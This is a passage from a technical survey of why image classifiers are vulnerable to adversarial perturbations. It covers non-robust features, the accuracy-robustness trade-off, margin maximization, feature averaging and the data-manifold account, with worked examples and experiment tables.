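As a made-up example, suppose that a 32×32 colour image contains a faint pattern of signs $s_i = \pm1$ across its 3,072 values. The class $y = \pm1$ shifts each value by $0.002\,s_i\,y$, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides the shift. A feature multiplies each value's deviation from its average by $s_i$ and adds up the results. The class shifts this sum by $3072 \times 0.002 \approx 6.1$, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072}\times 0.1 \approx 5.5$. After rescaling, the feature's correlation with the label is 0.74, and its sign alone gives the right class 87% of the time. If an attacker changes each value by 1/255, or about 0.0039,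 in the direction opposite to the class's shift, the sum moves by 12.0, the correlation drops to −0.71 and the accuracy drops to 14%.

The feature fails because the attacker can change each value by more than the class does. If the class instead changed 100 of the values by 0.2 each, their sum would shift by 20, and the same attack would reverse only 0.4 of that shift.

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as the sign of a weighted sum of features. Standard training lowers the loss by putting weight on any useful feature, even one that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so putting weight on such a feature raises the loss.

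None of this shows what the fragile patterns look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small but highly predictive parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They could instead be artefacts of a data set, unrelated to the object in the picture.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, standard training on images without them should give a robust network. Nobody knows how to edit such features out of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter them out. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 classifier, and measured the size of input changes by Euclidean length.

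1. They adversarially trained a network with a budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly over the image. Write $g(x)$ for the activations in its last layer before the output.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They altered the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its activations close to those of $x$, which means minimising $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ over the new image $x_r$.
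4. They gave $x_r$ the label $y$, and trained a new network on all the rebuilt images in the standard way.

The starting image is chosen at random, so its class has nothing to do with $y$. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the starting image, so it can't help to predict $y$. As a control, they rebuilt the images a second time with a standard network supplying $g$. All accuracies below are for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

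| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never trained on an attacked image, yet it classifies nearly half the test images correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.25. The control shows that rebuilding images does not produce robustness by itself. The control also loses almost as much clean accuracy, which suggests that rebuilding causes most of that drop. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 gradient steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 2%. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images don't merely encode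 the weights of the network that produced them.

The new network still lacks much of the original robustness. Ilyas and colleagues found that this is partly because some of the robustness does not carry over to unseen images, and partly because ordinary images differ from rebuilt ones. Under attacks with a budget of 0.25, the network's accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

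Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no ingredient of standard training, such as the optimiser or the residual connections, is enough to make a network vulnerable whatever data it trains on, because the same ingredients produced a partly robust network in this experiment. Ilyas and colleagues note that the procedure is also a form of distillation. The new network acquires some of the robust network's resistance, even though it trains on images and plain labels and never on the robust network's outputs.

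### Relabelling perturbed images

The rebuilt images show that removing some patterns improves robustness, but not that the fragile patterns are useful for classification. To test whether they are, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which, as far as possible, only the fragile patterns predict the label.

They took each training image $x$ and chose a target class $t$. They perturbed the image over 100 gradient steps, within a budget of 0.5, to lower a standard network's loss on $t$. They then added the perturbed image to a new training set with the label $t$. To a person, this set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on normal images with the right labels.

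They chose the target $t$ in two ways. In random relabelling, they drew $t$ at random for each image. In systematic relabelling, they always used the class after the original one in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". They ran both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. For the larger Restricted ImageNet images, they used a budget of 3.

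| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, systematic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The chance level on Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 original categories are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" could score well. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (systematic) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

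Random relabelling gives higher accuracy but weaker evidence. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a single robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning new labels at random leaves the feature uncorrelated with them. But if the attacker can then shift the feature by 0.1, every image relabelled "cat" gets a slightly higher value than before, and every image relabelled "dog" a slightly lower one. This creates a small correlation between the feature and the new labels, which a network could learn from. Gabriel Goh, one of the critics they were answering, showed that this does happen to some extent.

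With systematic relabelling, a network can't score well on the test set by learning from the visible feature. A cat labelled "dog" has a value of about 0.9 after the attack instead of 1, still well on the cat side, so a network that learned from this feature would call cats "dog". On CIFAR-10, the network trained on systematic relabels gave the true class for 43.7% of test images. It gave the next class in the list, which the visible features would have taught it, for only 16.2%. The fragile patterns outweighed the visible ones during training, even though both predicted the training labels.

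Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on a robust network. These perturbations barely change the features that a robust network uses, so the new network should learn mainly from the visible features. It did so after systematic relabelling, giving the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. After random relabelling, accuracy was 25.2%, well above chance, so leakage probably also contributes to the 63.3%.

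The systematic version also addresses a gap in the definitions, which can count the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part doesn't help predict the label. An attack on such a feature would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the resulting data would predict the wrong labels on new data.

Critics dispute how much the perturbations reveal about the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that arise from quirks of one classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates such "adversarial bugs" from examples that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether those features are useful outside supervised training.

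The basic finding does hold for other kinds of image. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random version of the experiment on five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides and X-rays, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The networks trained on relabelled images beat chance on all five. Their accuracy, averaged over classes, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. Because the labels were random, leakage may have raised accuracy here too.

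Mouton and colleagues also measured how much the fragile patterns help a network that can use all the other patterns too. Adversarially trained (robust) networks, which mostly do not use the fragile patterns, scored 2 to 12 points lower than standard networks on normal test images. On images with added noise, blur or altered contrast, the robust networks usually scored higher. On OctMNIST, for example, the robust network scored 60.90% and the standard one 27.72%. So the fragile patterns help only when new images closely resemble the training images. They can mislead even then, since *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

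### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and assigns a new point to the more likely class, which comes down to the sign of

$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu .$$

The gradient of this score with respect to the input is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the component of $\mu$ along each principal axis of $\Sigma$ by the variance along that axis, so the score changes fastest in directions where the classes differ and the data otherwise vary little.

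One example has two inputs, with $\mu = (1,\ 0.2)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01. The gap between the classes is five times as wide along the first input, but the second is the better predictor because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. The gradient is $(1,\ 20)$, which points almost entirely along the second input. The classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but a perturbation of length 0.5 cuts its accuracy to 1.2%.

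Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget limits a step's ordinary length, which is the same in every direction for a step of 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ instead measures a step $v$ in standard deviations of the data. A step of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first input and a whole one along the second. Non-robust features are the directions in which a step can be short in ordinary length but long in Mahalanobis distance.

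Their first theorem measures the cost of the mismatch. For an attacker who pays a price $C$ for longer perturbations, the extra loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2 - d ,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ are the variances and $C$ is large enough to make every $C\sigma_i^2$ exceed 1. With $C=200$, the two-input example gives 3.01. Spreading the same total variance equally over both inputs gives 0.04, which is the lowest value possible, because the two measures of distance then agree up to scale.

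Adversarial training leaves the learned mean at $\mu$ but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2} ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The proof covers small budgets, and limits the perturbation's average squared length instead of the length of each perturbation. The term $\tfrac1\lambda I$ adds the same variance in every direction, which hardly matters where the data already vary a lot and matters greatly where they do not. In the example, $\lambda = 4$ corresponds to a budget of about 0.5.

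| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variances | 1 and 0.01 | 1.46 and 0.31 |
| Gradient of the score | (1, 20) | (0.69, 0.66) |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means | 76° | 32° |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy after a perturbation of length 0.5 | 1.2% | 69.0% |

The robust classifier still uses the second input, but far less than its predictive value justifies. Its gradient also turns towards the line that joins the two class means. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest learned variance to the smallest, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that line can be as low as $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ for the least favourable $\mu$, and adversarial training always reduces $\kappa$. Here $\kappa$ falls from 100 to 4.8, so the largest possible angle falls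 from 79° to 41°.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The robust classifier in the example loses ten points of clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which every robust classifier has such a loss, however it is trained.

In this problem, one feature $x_1$ equals the label $y$ (1 or $-1$) with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 3072$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d \approx 0.054$, one weak feature has the same sign as $y$ about 52% of the time, but the average of all of them does 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$, about 0.11, can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9%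 of the time. The same attacker can't flip the sign of $x_1$, because that would take a change of at least 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. The limit comes from inputs in which $x_1$ indicates one class and the weak features follow the distribution of the other. On clean data, these inputs occur when $x_1$ is wrong, which is 5% of the time, so the classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack, identical inputs occur when $x_1$ is right, which is 95% of the time, and the classifier should follow $x_1$ instead. It can't do both because it can't distinguish the two cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of clean data, so it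 can follow $x_1$ on at most a fifth of these inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. The training method still matters. For a linear classifier with a standard loss and a slightly larger $\eta$, standard training provably gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both because the resulting classifier ignores the weak features.

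The experiments with real images mostly fit the theory. A CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% clean accuracy after standard training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% after adversarial training with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Mixing clean images into the training raised the last figure to 84.72% but cut robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. With very few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST digits, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew.

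They also trained linear classifiers, in which each pixel's weight is directly visible, to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label. Adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. This is much like the made-up example above, where a feature survives only if the class moves each value further than the attacker can. When they kept only the well-correlated pixels and used standard training, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

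This trade-off between accuracy and robustness is less certain for real photographs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attack in this toy problem does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the attacker changes the weak features, the input can fit the other class better than its own, so a changed answer is arguably correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because the classes in standard datasets are well separated. If so, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and the loss of accuracy would come from current training methods. Bunzel reports that some robust networks match or exceed the clean accuracy of the standard network used for comparison in one setting, CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

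Both sides could be right about the fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist, but point out that today's networks could still get their accuracy from patterns such a classifier would not use. They suggest this might be why networks beat people on some benchmarks. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training finds a different one that is accurate and fragile.

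### Transfer between architectures

If the fragile patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and an attack that reverses them for one network should work on others. This is clear in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where any classifier trained with standard methods relies on the weak features, and one attack can shift all of those features toward the wrong class.

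Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction with five architectures. They trained each on the systematically relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and used its accuracy on normal images to measure how well it learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and counted how often adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 fooled them. These attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the relabelled images. The pattern was the same when they counted only attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label.

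Nakkiran's adversarial examples also support the link. He designed them not to transfer between networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images. Engstrom and colleagues report that these examples fall on the same trend line as the five architectures.

The correlation is based on a small sample of five architectures, and it has another possible explanation. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might both learn more from the ResNet-50's perturbations and share more of its weaknesses, for reasons that have little to do with the data.

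### What the view implies about input gradients

On this view, a standard network's input gradient is large because the network has learned well. Training makes the output respond strongly to whatever predicts the label, including directions in which a tiny change is strong evidence about the class. In the Gaussian example, the best possible classifier has the gradient $(1, 20)$.

This would explain why strong derivative penalties reduce accuracy, which the theory of many small derivatives left open. It also fits the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted for each pixel, which look like noise for standard networks but follow edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. When they changed images along these gradients by much more than the perturbation budget used in training, the images for adversarially trained networks began to look like another class, while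 those for standard networks just looked noisy.

Ilyas and colleagues consider near-linearity an insufficient explanation for adversarial examples, because some occur where the network is not close to linear, and classifiers that are less linear have not proved more robust. Fragile patterns cannot be the whole explanation either, because networks with random weights have large gradients before any training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way features overlap inside a network, which is a property of the network as much as of the data.

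The copied-pixel experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with this view. Copying pixels doesn't alter how much the class affects each value or how much the attacker can change each value, so a robust pattern in the small image has an equally robust counterpart in the large one. Yet the networks became more vulnerable on the larger images but no more accurate.

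## The view that training settles on a fragile solution

In the copied-pixel experiment, standard training missed weights that would have preserved both accuracy and robustness. A third group of explanations starts from failures like this. A large network can usually fit its training data with many settings of its weights, some more robust than others, and the training method affects which one it reaches. A method's tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit is called its implicit bias, and on this view standard training is biased towards fragile solutions.

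Adversarial training finds more robust settings for ordinary architectures, so such settings exist. On real photographs, though, they usually classify clean images less accurately, so standard training has not simply overlooked an equally good solution. The clearest evidence for this view therefore comes from artificial data, where researchers can construct a network that is both accurate and robust and prove that training does not find it.

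### Why training maximizes a margin

In a two-class problem with labels $y=\pm1$, the sign of the network's output $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. The exponential loss on an example is $e^{-y f(x)}$, and the logistic loss behaves almost identically once the example is well classified. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so after the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the weights. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction converges.

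The examples with the smallest $y f(x)$ determine that direction. An example with an output of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with an output of 20, so training works almost entirely on the examples it has fitted least well. In effect, it looks for the direction that gives the largest outputs on those examples for a given size of weights. An equivalent way to write this is to fix the outputs and shrink the weights:

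$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i .$$

Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved a precise version for a simple kind of ReLU network. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a point where the network classifies every training example correctly, the network's weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of this problem. These are the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, but non-optimal points can also satisfy them.

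For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x$, this bias is good for robustness. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|$, so the smallest weights that give outputs of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network with a hidden layer, $\|\theta\|$ no longer measures distance in input space. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that small weights and robustness can conflict in such networks.

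### Three networks that fit the same data

Their introductory example has $d$ inputs and $d$ training examples. Example $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in position $i$ and zero everywhere else. The first half of the examples belong to class $+1$ and the rest to class $-1$. A robust network uses one hidden neuron per example:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac2d\,x_j^\top x - 1\right).$$

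Neuron $i$ outputs 1 on example $x_i$. Every other neuron receives an input of $-1$, so it outputs zero unless the example moves by at least $\sqrt d/2$.

Halving the weights and removing the biases makes neuron $j$ compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top x/d)$. The output on each training example is still exactly $1$ or $-1$, but all the other neurons are now at their thresholds. An attacker can move a positive example slightly towards all $d/2$ negative examples at once by adding $\tfrac4d$ times each of them. Each negative neuron then outputs $4/d$, and together they contribute $-2$, which changes the network's output from $1$ to $-1$. The perturbation has length $2\sqrt2$, however large $d$ is.

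Merging all the neurons of a class into one shrinks the weights much further. The merged neuron's weights are the sum of that class's examples, divided by $d$. The table compares the three networks for $d = 3072$, where every example has length 55.4.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Sum of squared weights and biases | Perturbation length needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 3,072 | 6,148 | at least 27.7 |
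| One neuron per example, no biases | 3,072 | 3,073 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2 | 3 | 1.00 |

All three networks fit the training data equally well, with outputs of exactly $\pm1$. The bias towards small weights strongly favours the least robust of them.

### The theorem

The general result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained on examples of length $\sqrt d$. Each class must make up at least a fixed fraction of the examples. The main condition limits the number of examples, $m$:

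$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} ,$$

where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples. A small $p$ means that the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Vardi and colleagues first prove that a robust network exists. If $p \le c\,d$ for some constant $c<1$, a network with one neuron per example classifies the whole training set correctly and withstands every perturbation up to a length of $\tfrac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$. They then prove that every network satisfying the KKT conditions fails against a single vector,

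$$z = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i ,$$

for a suitable $\eta > 0$. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, changes the predicted class. The length of $z$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, so if $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, a perturbation of constant length defeats a network that could have withstood one of order $\sqrt d$.

The proof relies on the KKT conditions, under which each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. In a neuron with a positive output weight (a positive neuron), this sum adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones. In a neuron with a negative output weight (a negative neuron), it does the reverse. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, moving the network's input along $-z$ lowers the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to every negative one. The first part of the move brings all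 the negative neurons up to their thresholds, and the rest increases their outputs until they outweigh those of the positive neurons.

The starting weights do not matter, as long as training fits every example. The vector $z$ also depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on every example and on every such network trained on that data. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

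However, the condition on $m$ is very restrictive. For random points with 3,072 coordinates, inner products have a typical size of about 55, so the theorem covers only about eight examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, many of them similar to one another. An extension of the theorem applies the condition only to the examples exactly at the margin, which have the smallest output, but it guarantees the perturbation only for those examples.

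Vardi and colleagues ran simulations with larger training sets, using random points with $d$ = 100 to 1,000 coordinates and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 31,600 for the largest $d$. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the class of every example within 10% of the margin, and at least 92% of the examples were that close. When there were as many examples as coordinates, the perturbation needed was almost the same size for networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden neurons. The effect therefore seems to occur more widely on data of this kind than the theorem shows. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorize them, and training continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, much longer than people train practical classifiers.

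### Feature averaging

Real classes contain groups of similar examples, such as tabby cats and white cats. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the solution that training reaches on data with this structure. The data form $k$ clusters, whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are perpendicular to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate.

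They prove that gradient descent gives every hidden neuron of a class nearly the same weights, a multiple of the sum of that class's centres. Up to scale, the network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in +}\mu_j^\top x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in -}\mu_j^\top x\Big) .$$

The gradient formula suggests why. Each training step takes the examples that activate a positive neuron, adds the positive ones to its weights, and subtracts the negative ones. Clusters of the same class share a label, so a neuron that starts with tiny weights collects all of its class's clusters about equally.

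The weakness is easy to work out by hand. Take $k = 10$, with clusters 1 to 5 in the positive class and 6 to 10 in the negative class, and an input exactly at $\mu_1$. The positive sum is $\mu_1^\top\mu_1 = d$ and the negative sum is 0. The attacker subtracts $t$ times each positive centre and adds $t$ times each negative centre, which gives

$$f = d\,(1-5t) - 5t\,d = d\,(1-10t).$$

The two sums are equal at $t = 0.1$. The perturbation then consists of ten perpendicular pieces, each of length $0.1\sqrt d$, so its total length is $0.1\sqrt d\times\sqrt{10} = 0.32\sqrt d$. For general $k$ the total length is $\sqrt{d/k}$, and making the perturbation slightly longer changes the class.

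A better classifier could withstand a perturbation more than twice as large. Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so no classifier can protect both beyond half that distance, $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 0.71\sqrt d$. After the attack, the input still contains 0.9 of $\mu_1$ and only 0.1 of each negative centre, so a network that compared it with each centre separately would easily classify it correctly. The averaging network fails because it adds up five small changes on each side. With 100 clusters, a perturbation of $0.10\sqrt d$ would be enough to fool it, while the most that any classifier could withstand would still be $0.71\sqrt d$.

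For $d = 3072$, the random noise in each example is about three times as long as this attack, but it mostly cancels out in both sums.

The averaged direction is a non-robust feature because it predicts the class well on clean data, but a small perturbation reverses its prediction. The data did not require a fragile feature, since each cluster centre is a robust feature by itself, but the network combined the centres into a fragile one. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks do something similar, though less neatly, by merging many local features that are each hard to change.

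Unlike the result on margins, this one holds after a finite number of steps, but it requires tiny initial weights, a fixed output layer, and an input dimension $d$ that grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$. Taken literally, that would mean billions of input dimensions for ten clusters. Averaging still appeared in a simulation with 10 clusters, 3,072 input dimensions and 1,000 examples.

### Finer labels as a remedy

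If averaging happens because the labels do not separate the clusters, labelling each cluster should prevent it, and Li and colleagues prove that it does. They train a network to predict each input's cluster, then add up the probabilities of each class's clusters to predict the class. Each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant factor.

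Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also construct a network that classifies every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, but still mixes the centres and fails under a perturbation whose length is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Gradient descent does not converge to that solution, so the same implicit bias that made the two-class network fragile produces a robust network when the labels are finer.

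They tested the remedy on real images with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. For CIFAR-10, they merged the first five classes into one class and the last five into another. For MNIST, they asked whether a digit was odd or even. They trained one network on these two-class labels and another on the original ten, then converted the ten-class outputs into a two-class answer. Under iterated attacks with a budget limiting the Euclidean size of the input change, the networks trained on ten labels were more robust on both data sets as the budget grew.

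They also looked for averaging directly. They replaced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with a small two-layer network and trained only the end of the resulting network. When the labels merged the ten classes into two groups of five, each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards all five classes in its group. With the original ten labels, each neuron's weights pointed mainly towards one class.

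These experiments change the labels and measure the result, so they show that finer labels improve robustness here. They are weaker evidence that averaging is the reason, because training with ten labels could also change what the earlier layers learn. Finer labels are at best a partial remedy, since standard CIFAR-10 classifiers already use all ten labels and their accuracy still falls to about zero under the usual attacks. If averaging also explains that failure, it must happen among patterns within each class, which nobody has labeled.

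### Derivatives across the data manifold

The clusters above spread out in every direction of the input space, but real photographs do not. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers describe real images as lying near a data manifold, a thin region with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, but a step across it leads away from anything in the training data.

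Standard training measures the loss only at training examples, so it barely constrains what the network does across the manifold. The effect is exact for a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has the form

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_i c_i\,x_i ,$$

where each $c_i$ is a number that depends on how well the model fits example $i$. Suppose that all the examples lie in a 100-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional input space. Every training step then moves $w$ within that subspace, and the part of $w$ perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. With standard initialization, that part has a length of about $\sqrt{2972/3072} = 0.98$. An attacker can therefore change the output by 0.98 with a perturbation of length 1 in a direction in which no training example ever varied. A little weight decay, which shrinks all the weights at every step,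 would remove this sensitivity without affecting the fit to the data.

In a deep network, the same weights affect the output along the manifold and across it, so training also changes the derivatives across it. But the loss on clean images doesn't penalize large derivatives in those directions. This fits the suggestion by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that, away from the training points, a network's gradients tend to return to the large values they had before training.

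In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) tested this account on CIFAR-10. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the manifold's directions at each image. They then split random noise into a part along the manifold and a part across it, and measured how much each part changed a ResNet18's output. They repeated this for networks trained with gradient penalties, with adversarial training, and with random noise, each at many strengths.

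Networks with little or no such regularization responded more to noise across the manifold than along it. As regularization increased, the response across the manifold fell steadily while the response along it stayed about the same. At high strengths, the response along the manifold also began to fall, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was the same for all three kinds of training.

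This suggests an answer to a question that the theory of many small derivatives left open, namely why mild derivative penalties cost almost no accuracy and strong ones cost a lot. The squared length of the input gradient is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part across it:

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2 = \|\nabla_x^{\text{along}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla_x^{\text{across}} f\|^2 .$$

A penalty on derivatives applies equally to those that are useful for classification and those that are not. Shrinking the useful ones tends to raise the classification loss, because the output has to change from one class to another, but shrinking the others does not. A mild penalty can therefore remove mostly useless derivatives, while a strong one has to remove useful ones too.

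The same account explains why a standard network's input gradients look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, a network is relatively insensitive to changes off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. They also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change an image to make it more plausible. The two were most similar at intermediate strengths, where the classifiers were still accurate but much less sensitive to changes off the manifold.

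The evidence that these derivatives cause adversarial vulnerability is indirect. Srinivas and colleagues applied random noise in the two sets of directions rather than attacking each set separately, and the accuracy of their manifold estimate depends on the autoencoder. Regularization also changes many properties of a network at once. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why training for robustness reduces the sensitivity across the manifold first.

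### What standard gradients highlight

Many tools for explaining a network's decisions rank pixels by the size of their derivatives, assuming that pixels with larger derivatives matter more. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that this assumption often fails for standard networks. They ranked each image's pixels by the derivative of the predicted class's logit, then made one data set that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. They trained a new network on each data set and compared the accuracies.

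For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels ranked lowest by gradient were more useful than those ranked highest whenever each set contained less than 40% of the image. For adversarially trained ResNets, the top-ranked pixels were clearly more useful. For simpler standard networks, the gradient rankings were sensible on house-number images but no better than chance on pictures of clothing.

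A second experiment shows one way this can happen. Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a fixed pattern that gave no information about the class. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the fixed pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients were large in both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks were large only around the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients were large only in the top block.

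In what Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images carry their signal. They link it to margin maximization through a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. On a simplified version of the data, one maximum-margin network has equally large gradients in every block that could contain the signal, and zero gradients in blocks that never contain it.

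The paper's smallest example shows the loss of robustness. Each input has ten values. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, which gives the class, and the rest are zero. A network that adds up the first five values is always right, but an attacker who can change each value by slightly more than 0.2 can reverse the sign of the sum. For example, if the first five values are $(1,0,0,0,0)$, changing each by 0.2 can give $(0.8,-0.2,-0.2,-0.2,-0.2)$, which sums to zero. A network that responded only to the value largest in magnitude could withstand changes of up to 0.5. In the experiment, standard training gave equal weight to all five positions, while adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 concentrated the gradient on the position that held the signal. The equal weighting resembles feature averaging, with positions in place of clusters.

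The leaked gradients fall on places that matter in other images, so they depend on the data as a whole and are not just left over from random initialization. The experiment does not show how much leakage contributes to the poor rankings on CIFAR-10, where nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative.

### Superposition

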